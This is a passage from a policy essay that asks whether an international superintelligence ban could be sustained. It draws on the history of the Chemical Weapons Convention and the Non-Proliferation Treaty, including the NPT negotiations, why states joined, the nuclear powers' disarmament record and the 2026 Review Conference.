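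Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### The chemical weapons precedent

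The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that the strongest states sometimes accept the same prohibition as everyone else. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Each party had to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight states declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The table gives approximate figures for five of them.

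| State | Declared stock (tonnes) | Destruction complete |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 | 2017 |
| United States | 28,000 | 2023 |
| Syria | 1,300 | 2016 |
| India | 1,000 | 2009 |
| Albania | 16 | 2007 |

Libya, Iraq and South Korea were the other states that declared chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed ten years for destruction, with an extension to 2012 at the latest. Russia missed that final deadline by five years and the United States by eleven, but neither acquired a right to keep its weapons, and the other parties did not leave in protest.

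The convention also gives states a more equal say in running it than MIRI's draft does. The parties elect the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council by region for two-year terms, and no state has a veto. The United States and Russia accepted these rules when they joined.

Chemical weapons were easier to give up than superintelligence would be. By the 1990s they had little military value for states with nuclear arsenals, and the American and Soviet governments had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), the British peer Lord Hunt concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence, but argues that they would also risk losing control of their own military systems. To accept a ban, their governments would have to take that risk seriously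 enough to stop seeking the advantage.

The chemical weapons ban can also survive cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The convention remained in force, and nearly every state still obeys it. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, as the argument above holds, a ban on it might not survive one comparable violation. MIRI's draft borrows the convention's rule that any party may demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no party used that rule in the convention's first 25 years.

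The convention's rules for industry are a better model for AI. Chemical companies may work with materials that could go into weapons, as long as they declare certain plants and open them to inspection, and monitored data centres would work in much the same way. But a superintelligence ban would still have no stockpile to destroy under observation. The danger would lie in the ability to build a superintelligence, and much of that ability would remain in the permitted data centres.

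The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent, because it applies the same rule to every state and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a leader who understood superintelligence would not want one. They accept that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think the true odds are far worse. Leaders may well disagree about those odds, and in that case Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the major powers threaten force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But the United States is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, so the strike is an example of enforcing an unequal rule.

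### A ban with no lawful way forward

MacAskill, for Forethought, tentatively calls an international AGI project feasible and desirable. Supporters of such a project have a serious objection to the fourth view, because a ban may be harder to sustain if nobody can lawfully develop the technology further. If a ban had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, because a state cheated successfully or the parties fell out, the chance of failure within fifty years would be about 64 per cent. Meanwhile, patients, companies and armies would keep asking for the benefits better AI might bring. An exempt project would give governments tempted to break the ban something to join, and its staff might discover how to make advanced AI safe.

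Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They foresee that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. But they reject the idea that an early start would solve the safety problem, for instance by setting the first human-level systems to work on it. They argue that such systems might not be able to solve it, and that more capable ones would already be dangerous. They would rather halt development for as long as the problem takes to solve, possibly decades.

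Their draft leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later. It lists a cautious, globally monitored development project among the conditions under which governments might lift the restrictions. They therefore disagree with MacAskill partly about timing. He would start the project while the limits applied to everyone else, whereas they would wait until researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems.

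An exempt project could also weaken the ban it depends on. Its successes would show excluded governments what they were missing, and its staff could take new methods home. Inspectors would also have a harder job. Finding a run above the limit proves a violation if all such runs are illegal, but if one developer may make them, inspectors must also establish whose run they have found and whether the chips came from the project's own data centres.

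## Why non-nuclear states signed and stayed

Critics of unequal bans have to explain why nearly every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If governments gave up the bomb for what the treaty promised them, MacAskill's shares are the right kind of offer. If the superpowers pressed them into it, as happened to the states that wanted weapons according to the theory of collusion, an AI ban needs enforcers more than inducements. And if most governments were safer once their neighbours had also renounced the bomb, as Nye thought, they might accept quite poor terms. Negotiating papers from the 1960s, the histories of a few states that could have built weapons, and one careful statistical study all bear on which explanation is right.

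### From the Irish resolution to a demand for balance

The negotiation began with a proposal that offered non-nuclear states only one benefit, safety. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and on 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. It asked governments to conclude an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons, or the knowledge to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty follow that outline.

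Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, treats the treaty as a combination of two arguments. The opening articles rest on Ireland's premise that any further spread of nuclear weapons endangers everyone. Articles IV, V, VI and X assume that a state could defend itself with a few nuclear weapons and deserves compensation for giving up that right. The slides would give the opening articles priority over these, which the governments that fought for the later articles would be unlikely to accept.

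Those governments made their demand in 1965. The United States and the Soviet Union had put forward rival drafts that summer, both about what a nuclear power could share with its allies. In November the Assembly set aside the superpowers' competing resolutions and adopted Resolution 2028, proposed by the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee, which included India, Mexico, Sweden and Egypt. The vote was 93 to none, with five abstentions (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). The resolution required the treaty to have no loopholes, to be a step towards disarmament, and to embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

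The word "balance" was useful to both sides because non-nuclear states could judge every later draft by it, while the superpowers could claim after each concession that the draft was now balanced.

### What the superpowers' drafts left out

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva presented identical drafts of the treaty. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive, 2008), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that the article on inspections was blank because the two governments could not agree on its text, and that disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as India's delegate complained.

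The dispute over inspections concerned the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, who already inspected one another's plants and saw no need for IAEA inspections. All of them belonged to NATO, so the Soviet government suspected that they wanted to escape proper inspection. The United States proposed letting non-nuclear states make inspection agreements with the IAEA individually or jointly. The Soviet Union accepted this in January 1968, and the European allies kept a role for their own inspectors.

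Mexico did most to shape Articles IV, V and VI. It was the first government to propose a separate article on disarmament, which became Article VI. It also pressed for fuller cooperation on nuclear energy (Article IV) and access to peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V). American officials listened because they worried that countries such as West Germany, India and Japan would give the treaty only lukewarm support unless the nuclear powers accepted obligations too. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* quotes them on the non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

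The United States and the Soviet Union opposed obligations that would restrict their own weapons. In May 1968, when the treaty was before the General Assembly in New York, Mexico proposed that Article VI commit the nuclear powers to negotiate a halt to the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. The State Department objected that verifying this would mean standing guard over every weapon. It told its delegates to join the Soviet Union in opposing all the Mexican amendments, but had to accept some changes in wording, including to parts of Articles IV and V. These concessions were minor for the United States, since it could share reactor technology without giving up any warheads.

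The United States wanted a permanent treaty, but its allies Italy and West Germany won a fixed term of twenty-five years that the parties could extend. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had suggested that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb only if the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament and on protection against nuclear attack. This would have given the excluded states an enforceable condition, which Article VI never did. Adrian Fisher, a senior American negotiator, thought the proposal competed with the treaty and that Italy might be looking for a way to drop the treaty.

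The right to withdraw is harder to count as a concession, because the superpowers had already put a similar clause in their 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and carried it into their drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause still mattered to hesitant governments because it gave a state that regretted signing a lawful way out.

Non-nuclear states also wanted a binding promise about their security but did not get one. In February 1968 George Bunn, an American negotiator, discussed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against them with Yuli Vorontsov of the Soviet embassy. The American version covered every non-nuclear party that was not taking part in an attack supported by a nuclear-armed state. Vorontsov replied that this would forbid a Soviet nuclear attack on West Germany, even though American nuclear weapons were stationed there. The United States refused to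 treat allies that hosted its weapons differently from other states, so a joint pledge was impossible. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed even a separate American pledge because it might lead to further limits on their options.

Non-nuclear states were left with Security Council Resolution 255, adopted on 19 June 1968. In it, the council welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would seek immediate council action to help any non-nuclear party that faced nuclear attack or the threat of it. Each of the three could veto that action.

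American officials had prepared carefully for the Assembly's vote, held a week earlier. In April the State Department planned to isolate the countries close to a nuclear capability, such as India, from the "overwhelming majority" that had no prospect of building a weapon. It expected the majority to want the safety the treaty offered. United Nations records show that the superpowers and Britain also found varied co-sponsors for their resolution, including Ireland, Iran, Morocco and Poland. The 95 states that voted in favour included Israel, which never signed the treaty, and Taiwan, which signed and later worked on nuclear weapons. France, Brazil and Argentina abstained. An Argentine diplomat called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

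Most of the 95 gave up little by signing, because they could not have built nuclear weapons anyway. In return, they got similar promises from their neighbours and some hope of getting reactors. Governments that could have built the bomb had more to lose, and the most important of these were American allies.

### The allies' bargain

American allies already had the protection non-aligned states were asking for. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Since 1957 NATO had gone further, with the United States storing nuclear warheads in allied countries under American guard and training allied forces to deliver them. In a war, the president could release the weapons to NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American, and allied aircraft or missile units could then fire them. This arrangement, called nuclear sharing, was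 the main obstacle to agreement on Articles I and II.

The United States had also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that several NATO members would jointly own and crew. American officials hoped it would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say in nuclear strategy without giving it a bomb. The Soviet government saw the fleet as the first step towards a German bomb. The Soviet draft of September 1965 therefore barred non-nuclear states from any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, thought this wording would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements as well. He guessed that the Soviet Union might drop the wording if the United States gave up the fleet.

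Events followed his guess closely. President Johnson abandoned the fleet and instead offered allies a permanent committee for nuclear planning. Early in 1966, he wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defining proliferation as a non-nuclear state acquiring its own nuclear capability, or the ability to fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. By June the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was telling American officials that NATO's present arrangements did not concern his government. Negotiators settled the treaty's language over a week in a New York hotel that September. The treaty forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons "or of control over" them, and omits the word "participate". Alberque, who worked for NATO when he wrote his study, concludes that the Soviet Union gave up its hope of weakening the alliance in exchange for assurance that West Germany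 would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

The United States interpreted the treaty as permitting whatever it did not prohibit. It argued that no transfer took place because American troops held the weapons in peacetime, and that the treaty would no longer apply if the president released them in a general war. It gave this explanation to its allies in written answers in April 1967 and showed it to the Soviet government.

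Researchers disagree about how much other governments knew. Nassauer (2000), in *Nuclear Weapons, NATO, and the EU*, told delegates at a United Nations conference that many signatories had not known that NATO read the treaty this way, or had not fully understood the implications. Against such claims, Alberque argues that the press, scholars and speakers at the United Nations all discussed the arrangements openly at the time. Both may be right, since a diplomat could know that American warheads were in Germany without knowing the legal theory about wartime. The American government published its written answers when it sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1968, after more than fifty states had signed.

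Russia has called nuclear sharing a violation of the treaty since 2014, breaking with the position the Soviet Union had taken since the mid-1960s. *2026 NPT Review Conference* (Oak 2026), an Indian study, reports that Russia's submission to this year's conference listed sharing among the factors harming strategic stability. Its 2020 submission had not mentioned the subject. Russia also objected to what it described as growing nuclear coordination among European states. By then it had stationed its own nuclear weapons in Belarus.

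NATO replies that the arrangements are older than the treaty and that the other parties knew of them when they negotiated it, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence as arms control hopes face 'grave challenges'*. The accusation is a weak legal complaint coming from Russia, whose predecessor helped write the treaty's wording. Other lawyers still find the matter hard, and Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* calls it intractable in its subtitle.

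Countries with no interest in NATO's defeat have made a better complaint about nuclear protection. Oak reports that Egypt said in 2023 that non-nuclear states under another country's nuclear protection could not be fully complying, because the treaty's preamble is about the security of all peoples. South Africa and Brazil said in 2024 that such arrangements contradict the treaty's spirit. The United States replies that its protection reduces the incentive for allies to build their own weapons. That is probably true, but in saying so the United States also concedes that some of the 186 non-nuclear states received much more for signing than others. Egypt signed the same treaty as Belgium, a NATO member, but has a nuclear-armed neighbour and no nuclear protector.

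### Five governments that could have built a bomb

West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, but it had made no such promise to the Soviet Union. By January 1968 Chancellor Kiesinger thought his country should not block the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although he disliked its duration and inflexibility. His finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, who led a party the coalition needed, opposed it. German officials feared that the treaty might outlast NATO's founding treaty, leaving West Germany with neither allied protection nor nuclear weapons of its own. President Johnson responded by reaffirming American alliances in his speech at the signing ceremony.

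The United States also pressured West Germany to sign. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Strauss in July that if West Germany did not sign, Western governments as well as the Soviet Union would suspect its intentions. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that American threats to withdraw protection had thwarted German nuclear ambitions. West Germany signed in November 1969, after Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor. It ratified in 1975.

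Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had declared in 1967 that his country would not possess, make or admit nuclear weapons. But in June 1968 Japanese diplomats told Rusk that some people at home thought it imprudent to sign the treaty while China had the bomb. They also declined to co-sponsor the Assembly's resolution, because the public would conclude that the government had stopped seeking improvements such as fairer inspections. That October the Soviet Union put what a Japanese official called heavy pressure on Tokyo to sign. Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976. By then the United States had renewed its promise of nuclear protection and Japan had won inspection terms comparable with Euratom's.

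South Korea is the clearest case of pressure. It signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. That May, in a study for the State Department, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance had warned that states could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", the point at which they could quickly assemble a bomb. He thought only a continued American presence abroad would dissuade them, and that a major withdrawal could lead to a rapid spread of weapons. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

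South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, while this programme was under way. Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor, so the prospect of technology persuaded the government to accept the treaty but not to obey it. American officials then warned that the French purchase would endanger the whole security relationship and the financing of a further reactor, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan also worked on weapons after ratifying in 1970. It stopped under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior scientist defected with evidence.

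In these two cases the treaty mattered because it gave other governments firm grounds for coercing a state if it broke its binding commitment. CSSS's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019) describes how the treaty worked alongside older tools that Gavin also lists, such as arms sales and security guarantees. The United States could demand that South Korea keep a promise, which a proud government can accept more easily than a demand to give up a right.

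Sweden belonged to no alliance that it could have lost by building a nuclear weapon. Its scientists and officers had worked towards one since the late 1940s, and the armed forces at first wanted it. The money would have come out of the budget for aircraft and other conventional forces. Women in the governing Social Democratic Party campaigned against the bomb, and the government repeatedly put off a decision. By the mid-1960s the officers had lost their enthusiasm, and Sweden signed the treaty in August 1968. Security played some part, since Sweden had secretly prepared to receive Western military help in a war, as a government commission later documented. No outside power forced the decision, and the treaty's benefits came too late to have caused it.

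South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons of its own and then given them up. In 1968 American officials were planning to send experts to Pretoria to answer questions about the treaty, but South Africa stayed out and completed six bombs. President de Klerk ordered their destruction after he took office in 1989. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in 1993. He attributed the decision to the end of the Cold War and the Cuban withdrawal from Angola. Mazrui's racial explanation and the wish to end South Africa's isolation are also consistent with the timing. The treaty gave de Klerk a recognised way to prove that the weapons were gone, and IAEA inspectors confirmed his account.

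| State | Joined the treaty | What it gave up | What seems to have weighed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 | The chance of a national or shared force | American protection, with pressure from both superpowers |
| Japan | Signed 1970, ratified 1976 | An option its industry could have supported | American protection and public dislike of the bomb |
| South Korea | Signed 1968, ratified 1975 | A secret programme | Fear of losing American protection |
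| Sweden | Signed 1968, ratified 1970 | Research towards a weapon | Cost and opposition at home |
| South Africa | Acceded 1991 | Six bombs | Fewer threats nearby and the wish to end isolation |

None of the five gave up its weapons or plans mainly because of what Articles IV, V and VI promised. But these states have the greatest capacity to build nuclear weapons, and four of them are friends or clients of the United States or had been counting on Western help. We can learn little from them about Ghana or Peru, or about a capable state hostile to both superpowers.

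France and China could have joined the treaty but refused for more than two decades, until 1992. In 1968, French ministers publicly called the treaty a sham, while French diplomats privately told the Soviet Union that they would encourage West Germany to sign. France thus hoped to gain from its neighbour's restraint without promising anything itself. More than 130 non-nuclear states joined during those years, although two of the five nuclear powers had no obligations to them under the treaty. This suggests that the non-nuclear states did not regard the nuclear powers' promises as a condition of joining.

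### Did the treaty change anyone's mind?

The treaty may have changed very little, which would be the most serious problem for all three explanations. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the dispute. Pessimists believe that states join when they have already decided against the bomb, so membership reflects their intentions without changing them. Optimists reply that inspections make cheating easier to detect and that the owners of civil reactors lobby their governments to comply. Both camps accept that only one party, North Korea, has gone on to build a bomb, and that it announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

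Comparing members with non-members cannot settle the dispute. Suppose that ninety out of a hundred states have no interest in nuclear weapons and the other ten do. If the ninety join the treaty and five of the ten outsiders start weapons programmes, half of the outsiders and none of the members will have such programmes. The treaty would look effective even though it had not changed any state's decision.

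The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They counted 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Their own data consist of country-years, so Japan in 1975 and Japan in 1977 are separate observations. They first estimated how likely each state was to ratify, based on its characteristics. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it that were similar on this and other measures. Finally, they used the matched pairs in a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once.

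They estimated the probability that a state would be pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. Among a hundred similar states, about seven would have weapons programmes if none had joined and about one if all had.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but explains why it may still be wrong. The matching works only if the researchers can measure what governments want, and a government that wants a bomb has reason to hide it. Two states could look identical in the data even though one had secretly decided never to build a weapon. If that state joined, the treaty would appear to have caused a choice made earlier. Ratification can mislead in the other direction too, as South Korea's did in 1975. Historians also disagree about when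 secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few programmes that recoding two or three could change the result.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests showed that only a very strong hidden factor would reverse their finding. This makes it hard to believe that the treaty merely separated states already willing to forgo nuclear weapons from those that were not. CSIS nevertheless doubts that any statistical method can prove the effect, because nobody assigned states to the treaty at random.

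A firm estimate of the treaty's effect would also not show how it restrained its members. If South Korea stopped because it feared losing American troops, its later years without a programme still count in the treaty's favour. So do the years of a Swedish government that had lost interest in nuclear weapons and of a poor country that wanted a research reactor. Etel Solingen, an American political scientist, credits the regime with some successes but thinks leaders' need to survive in domestic politics often mattered more. Her explanation fits Sweden well, but the data would not distinguish it from fear of inspectors.

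### What would settle it

Cabinet papers from the time of each decision would be the best evidence of why governments signed and stayed. If compensation persuaded them, their ministers should have weighed reactors and disarmament promises before deciding, and the decision should have changed with the terms. The German and Japanese discussions that American diplomats recorded are mostly about protection, the treaty's length and equal treatment in inspections. But officials tend to give foreign diplomats the arguments that might win concessions from the diplomats' government. Few comparable papers from African, Asian and Latin American states have come to light.

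Non-nuclear members never received the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions promised in Article V, yet hardly any left over that or over the slow pace of disarmament. South Korea, by contrast, began a weapons programme within a few years of American protection weakening. These two facts suggest that capable states stayed because of protection rather than the treaty's written promises.

Europe now faces a larger test of the same kind. Oak reports that the American defence strategy of January 2026 promises allies only limited support, and that President Trump has talked of leaving NATO. In March France invited several countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, to take part in its nuclear exercises, but the French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons. If American protection lapsed, French protection proved unconvincing, and Germany and Poland still kept to the treaty,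 protection would look less important than the South Korean case suggests.

A state gains from its neighbours' restraint whether or not it joins the treaty. VCDNP's *Memo from New York* (2026) summarises an argument that India, which never signed, benefits from the treaty today. Nye's explanation, safety, can therefore account for why a government wants the ban to exist, but it accounts for why the government accepts the ban for itself only if the government believes its own signature will affect what its neighbours do. Pakistan's officials said in 1968 that they would not sign unless India did, and Rusk expected Brazil's delay to hold up Argentina and Chile. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and both joined the treaty later that decade. This supports Nye, although both countries had also replaced military governments with elected ones.

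The best evidence for compensation would be a capable state that had no nuclear protector and a nuclear-armed rival next door, but joined for the benefits. Egypt comes close. It signed in 1968 but at first would not ratify while Israel stayed out. It ratified in 1981, when it wanted Western power reactors. It did not get the reactors, but it remained a member and a persistent critic. By 1981, however, Egypt had made peace with Israel and was receiving large sums in American aid, so American influence or a smaller threat could also explain its decision. The minutes of the Egyptian cabinet would show which of these its ministers discussed.

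## Whether broken promises have weakened the nuclear treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised in 1968 to negotiate on disarmament, and China and France made the same promise when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The five expanded the promise in 1995, 2000 and 2010, and have kept only part of it. The treaty's membership suggests that resentment does not destroy an unequal ban. The treaty still has 191 parties, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving, although some politicians in Iran want their country to leave too.

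### What the parties traded in 1995

The treaty's first term ended in 1995, and a conference in New York had to decide how long to extend it. The United States, its allies and Russia wanted no end date. Indonesia and some other non-aligned states preferred a series of fixed terms, which would have let the non-nuclear states judge the five nuclear-weapon states before each renewal. By early May more than a hundred governments had backed a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, enough for a majority. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, did not want a vote that would put the dissent on record, so he assembled a package that the parties could adopt without one.

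In return for making the treaty permanent, the non-nuclear states got two decisions and a resolution. One decision provided for closer reviews of how the parties were carrying out the treaty. The other, which grew out of a South African proposal, set goals for disarmament. Governments were to agree by 1996 on a treaty banning all nuclear tests and start talks at once on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut their arsenals.

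The resolution called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and accept full inspections, and it supported a zone there free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored it. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official who served on Canada's delegation at the time, considers it an essential part of what persuaded Arab states to accept the treaty's indefinite extension. Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates joined the treaty within two years, but Israel never has.

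The extension took effect immediately and without conditions, but the goals agreed in exchange were political commitments with no penalty for missing them. South Africa reminded the 2026 conference that the extension had not given the five nuclear-weapon states a permanent right to nuclear weapons. That is a fair reading of the law, but the parties cannot limit the treaty's duration again without an amendment, which any of the five could veto.

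### How far the five kept their word

At the 2000 Review Conference the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament, and agreed to hold a 2012 conference on creating a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

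| Promise | When made | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a test-ban treaty | 1995 | Opened for signature in 1996; not in force, because nine states whose ratification it needs have not ratified, including China, Russia and the United States |
| Negotiate an end to making fissile material for weapons | 1995, 2000 | No treaty; the talks have stalled for decades |
| Preserve the treaty limiting missile defences and bring the START II arms treaty into force | 2000 | The United States left the first in 2002; START II never took effect |
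| Cut arsenals | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Large American and Russian cuts; New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 |
| Hold a conference on a Middle East zone | 2010 | Did not take place; Israel has stayed away from a later United Nations process |
| Eliminate nuclear weapons | 2000 | No date and no negotiations |

The best part of the disarmament record is the fall in warheads, from about 70,000 worldwide in the mid-1980s to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. The 2026 figure is a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count, reported in the Iranian news site Tabnak's *خطر هستهای به جای انرژی هستهای!*. Most of the fall came from the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads. That work is slowing, and all nine nuclear-armed states spent 2025 modernising their weapons.

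The American and Russian governments made these cuts largely for their own reasons, such as cost and the end of the Cold War. Other promises lapsed when politics changed in one country. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. By the 2005 Review Conference, the Bush administration was unwilling to reaffirm the steps agreed in 2000, and that conference also failed. Non-nuclear states could do little to influence any of these decisions.

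States without nuclear weapons could not get a court to intervene either. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI obliges states to conclude disarmament negotiations, not only to pursue them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear bombs, sued the nuclear-armed states in 2014 for failing to do so. Two years later the court dismissed the three cases that had gone forward, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the case against Britain, and the president's casting vote decided it.

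Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. The United States and Russia have had no agreed limits on their arsenals since February 2026, for the first time since 1972, and no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions. It would be harder to make that charge about 2011, when New START had just come into force. The five have done worse on disarmament in recent years than over the whole period since 1995.

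### The Review Conference of 2026

The eleventh Review Conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, chaired by Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the United Nations. He circulated a draft unusually early and cut it from 13 pages to 8 as delegations objected.

The section on disarmament lost the most, because the five removed nearly everything specific. According to the United Nations, the first draft had referred to a successor to New START, no first use of nuclear weapons, and a halt in producing fissile material. It had also contained stronger wording on legally binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states. None of this survived, and neither did a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024. Rauf reports that Russia alone had opposed earlier wording on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems.

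The conference's final draft called on the five nuclear-weapon states to engage in "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". This is less than the treaty requires, because Article VI already obliges them to pursue negotiations, as Libby Flatoff, who attended the conference, points out in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

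Observers disagree about how much of the earlier promises the draft preserved. Kimball thinks it would have formally reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph and found that the parties would only have "recalled" those commitments. In diplomatic language, a government that recalls a promise acknowledges having made it but does not reaffirm that it still accepts it. Rauf also quotes the American delegation's closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Canada, an American ally, asked the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word".

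The non-nuclear majority overcame American opposition to keep a passage urging the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test-ban treaty and maintain their testing moratoriums, although Rauf notes that the draft no longer recognized a norm against testing.

Paragraph 15 finally stopped agreement. It was the only passage still in brackets on the last day, and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) gives its full text. Most of it is general, expressing serious concern about states that break their inspection agreements and calling for a prompt return to compliance. It ends by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons."

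The American delegation insisted on that clause. Iran objected to being singled out, and to the removal of earlier wording that condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The clause also went further than the treaty. Article II forbids Iran nuclear weapons only while Iran is a party, and Article X allows any party to leave, but the clause's "never" would apply even if Iran left.

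Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made the objectors block it publicly. He decided not to, reportedly at China's suggestion, so no state formally blocked consensus. The American representative blamed Iran anyway. He told the closing meeting that his government had been ready to accept the draft, and that the Review Conference process might have lost its relevance.

The United States then proposed adopting paragraphs 37 to 43, on strengthening the review process, as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it and China objected that adopting one part of a package was selective. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says that Iran also helped block it. The paragraphs would have had the five nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports with the other parties, which many governments wanted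 as a way to hold them to account. Earlier drafts had required interactive sessions in every review cycle, but Elbahtimy found that the final version provided for them only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary". The blocked decision would therefore have achieved little, but it was the only new obligation towards the other parties that the five were close to accepting.

### Separating the war from the inequality

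Three conferences in a row have now failed, which had never happened before. The table sets these alongside two earlier failures.

| Conference | What prevented agreement | Who refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A demand for progress on a test ban | Mexico and other non-nuclear states |
| 2005 | The agenda, and whether to reaffirm earlier promises | The United States, Egypt and Iran, among others |
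| 2015 | A plan for the Middle East conference promised in 2010 | The United States, Britain and Canada |
| 2022 | Wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation | Russia |
| 2026 | The paragraph on Iran | The United States and Iran |

Resentment over disarmament clearly caused the 1990 review conference to fail, when non-nuclear states thought a weak final document was worse than none. Five years later the same parties made the treaty permanent. In 2015 and 2022 it was nuclear-weapon states that refused to accept the final document, and Canada joined two of them in 2015. In 2026 most of the disappointed states appeared willing to let a poor draft through. Elbahtimy, who attended, describes widespread indifference to the draft's fate among the treaty's traditional supporters.

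Chatham House names the Iran war as the main reason the 2026 conference failed to adopt a document, but thinks other disputes might have had the same result without it. Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons, which angered South Korea, and the wording on the Ukrainian nuclear plant was still unsettled. If the United States and Iran had come to terms, the conference would probably have adopted a thin document or broken down over one of these disputes. Either way, the disarmament text would have been nearly empty because of resistance from the five nuclear-weapon states.

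Chatham House also recalls the 1985 conference, which met when nuclear arsenals were near their peak and four years after Israel had destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The parties agreed on a document because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get it. The five nuclear-weapon states' record on disarmament was hardly better then than it is now, so the agreement fits the theory that the treaty depends on the strongest powers.

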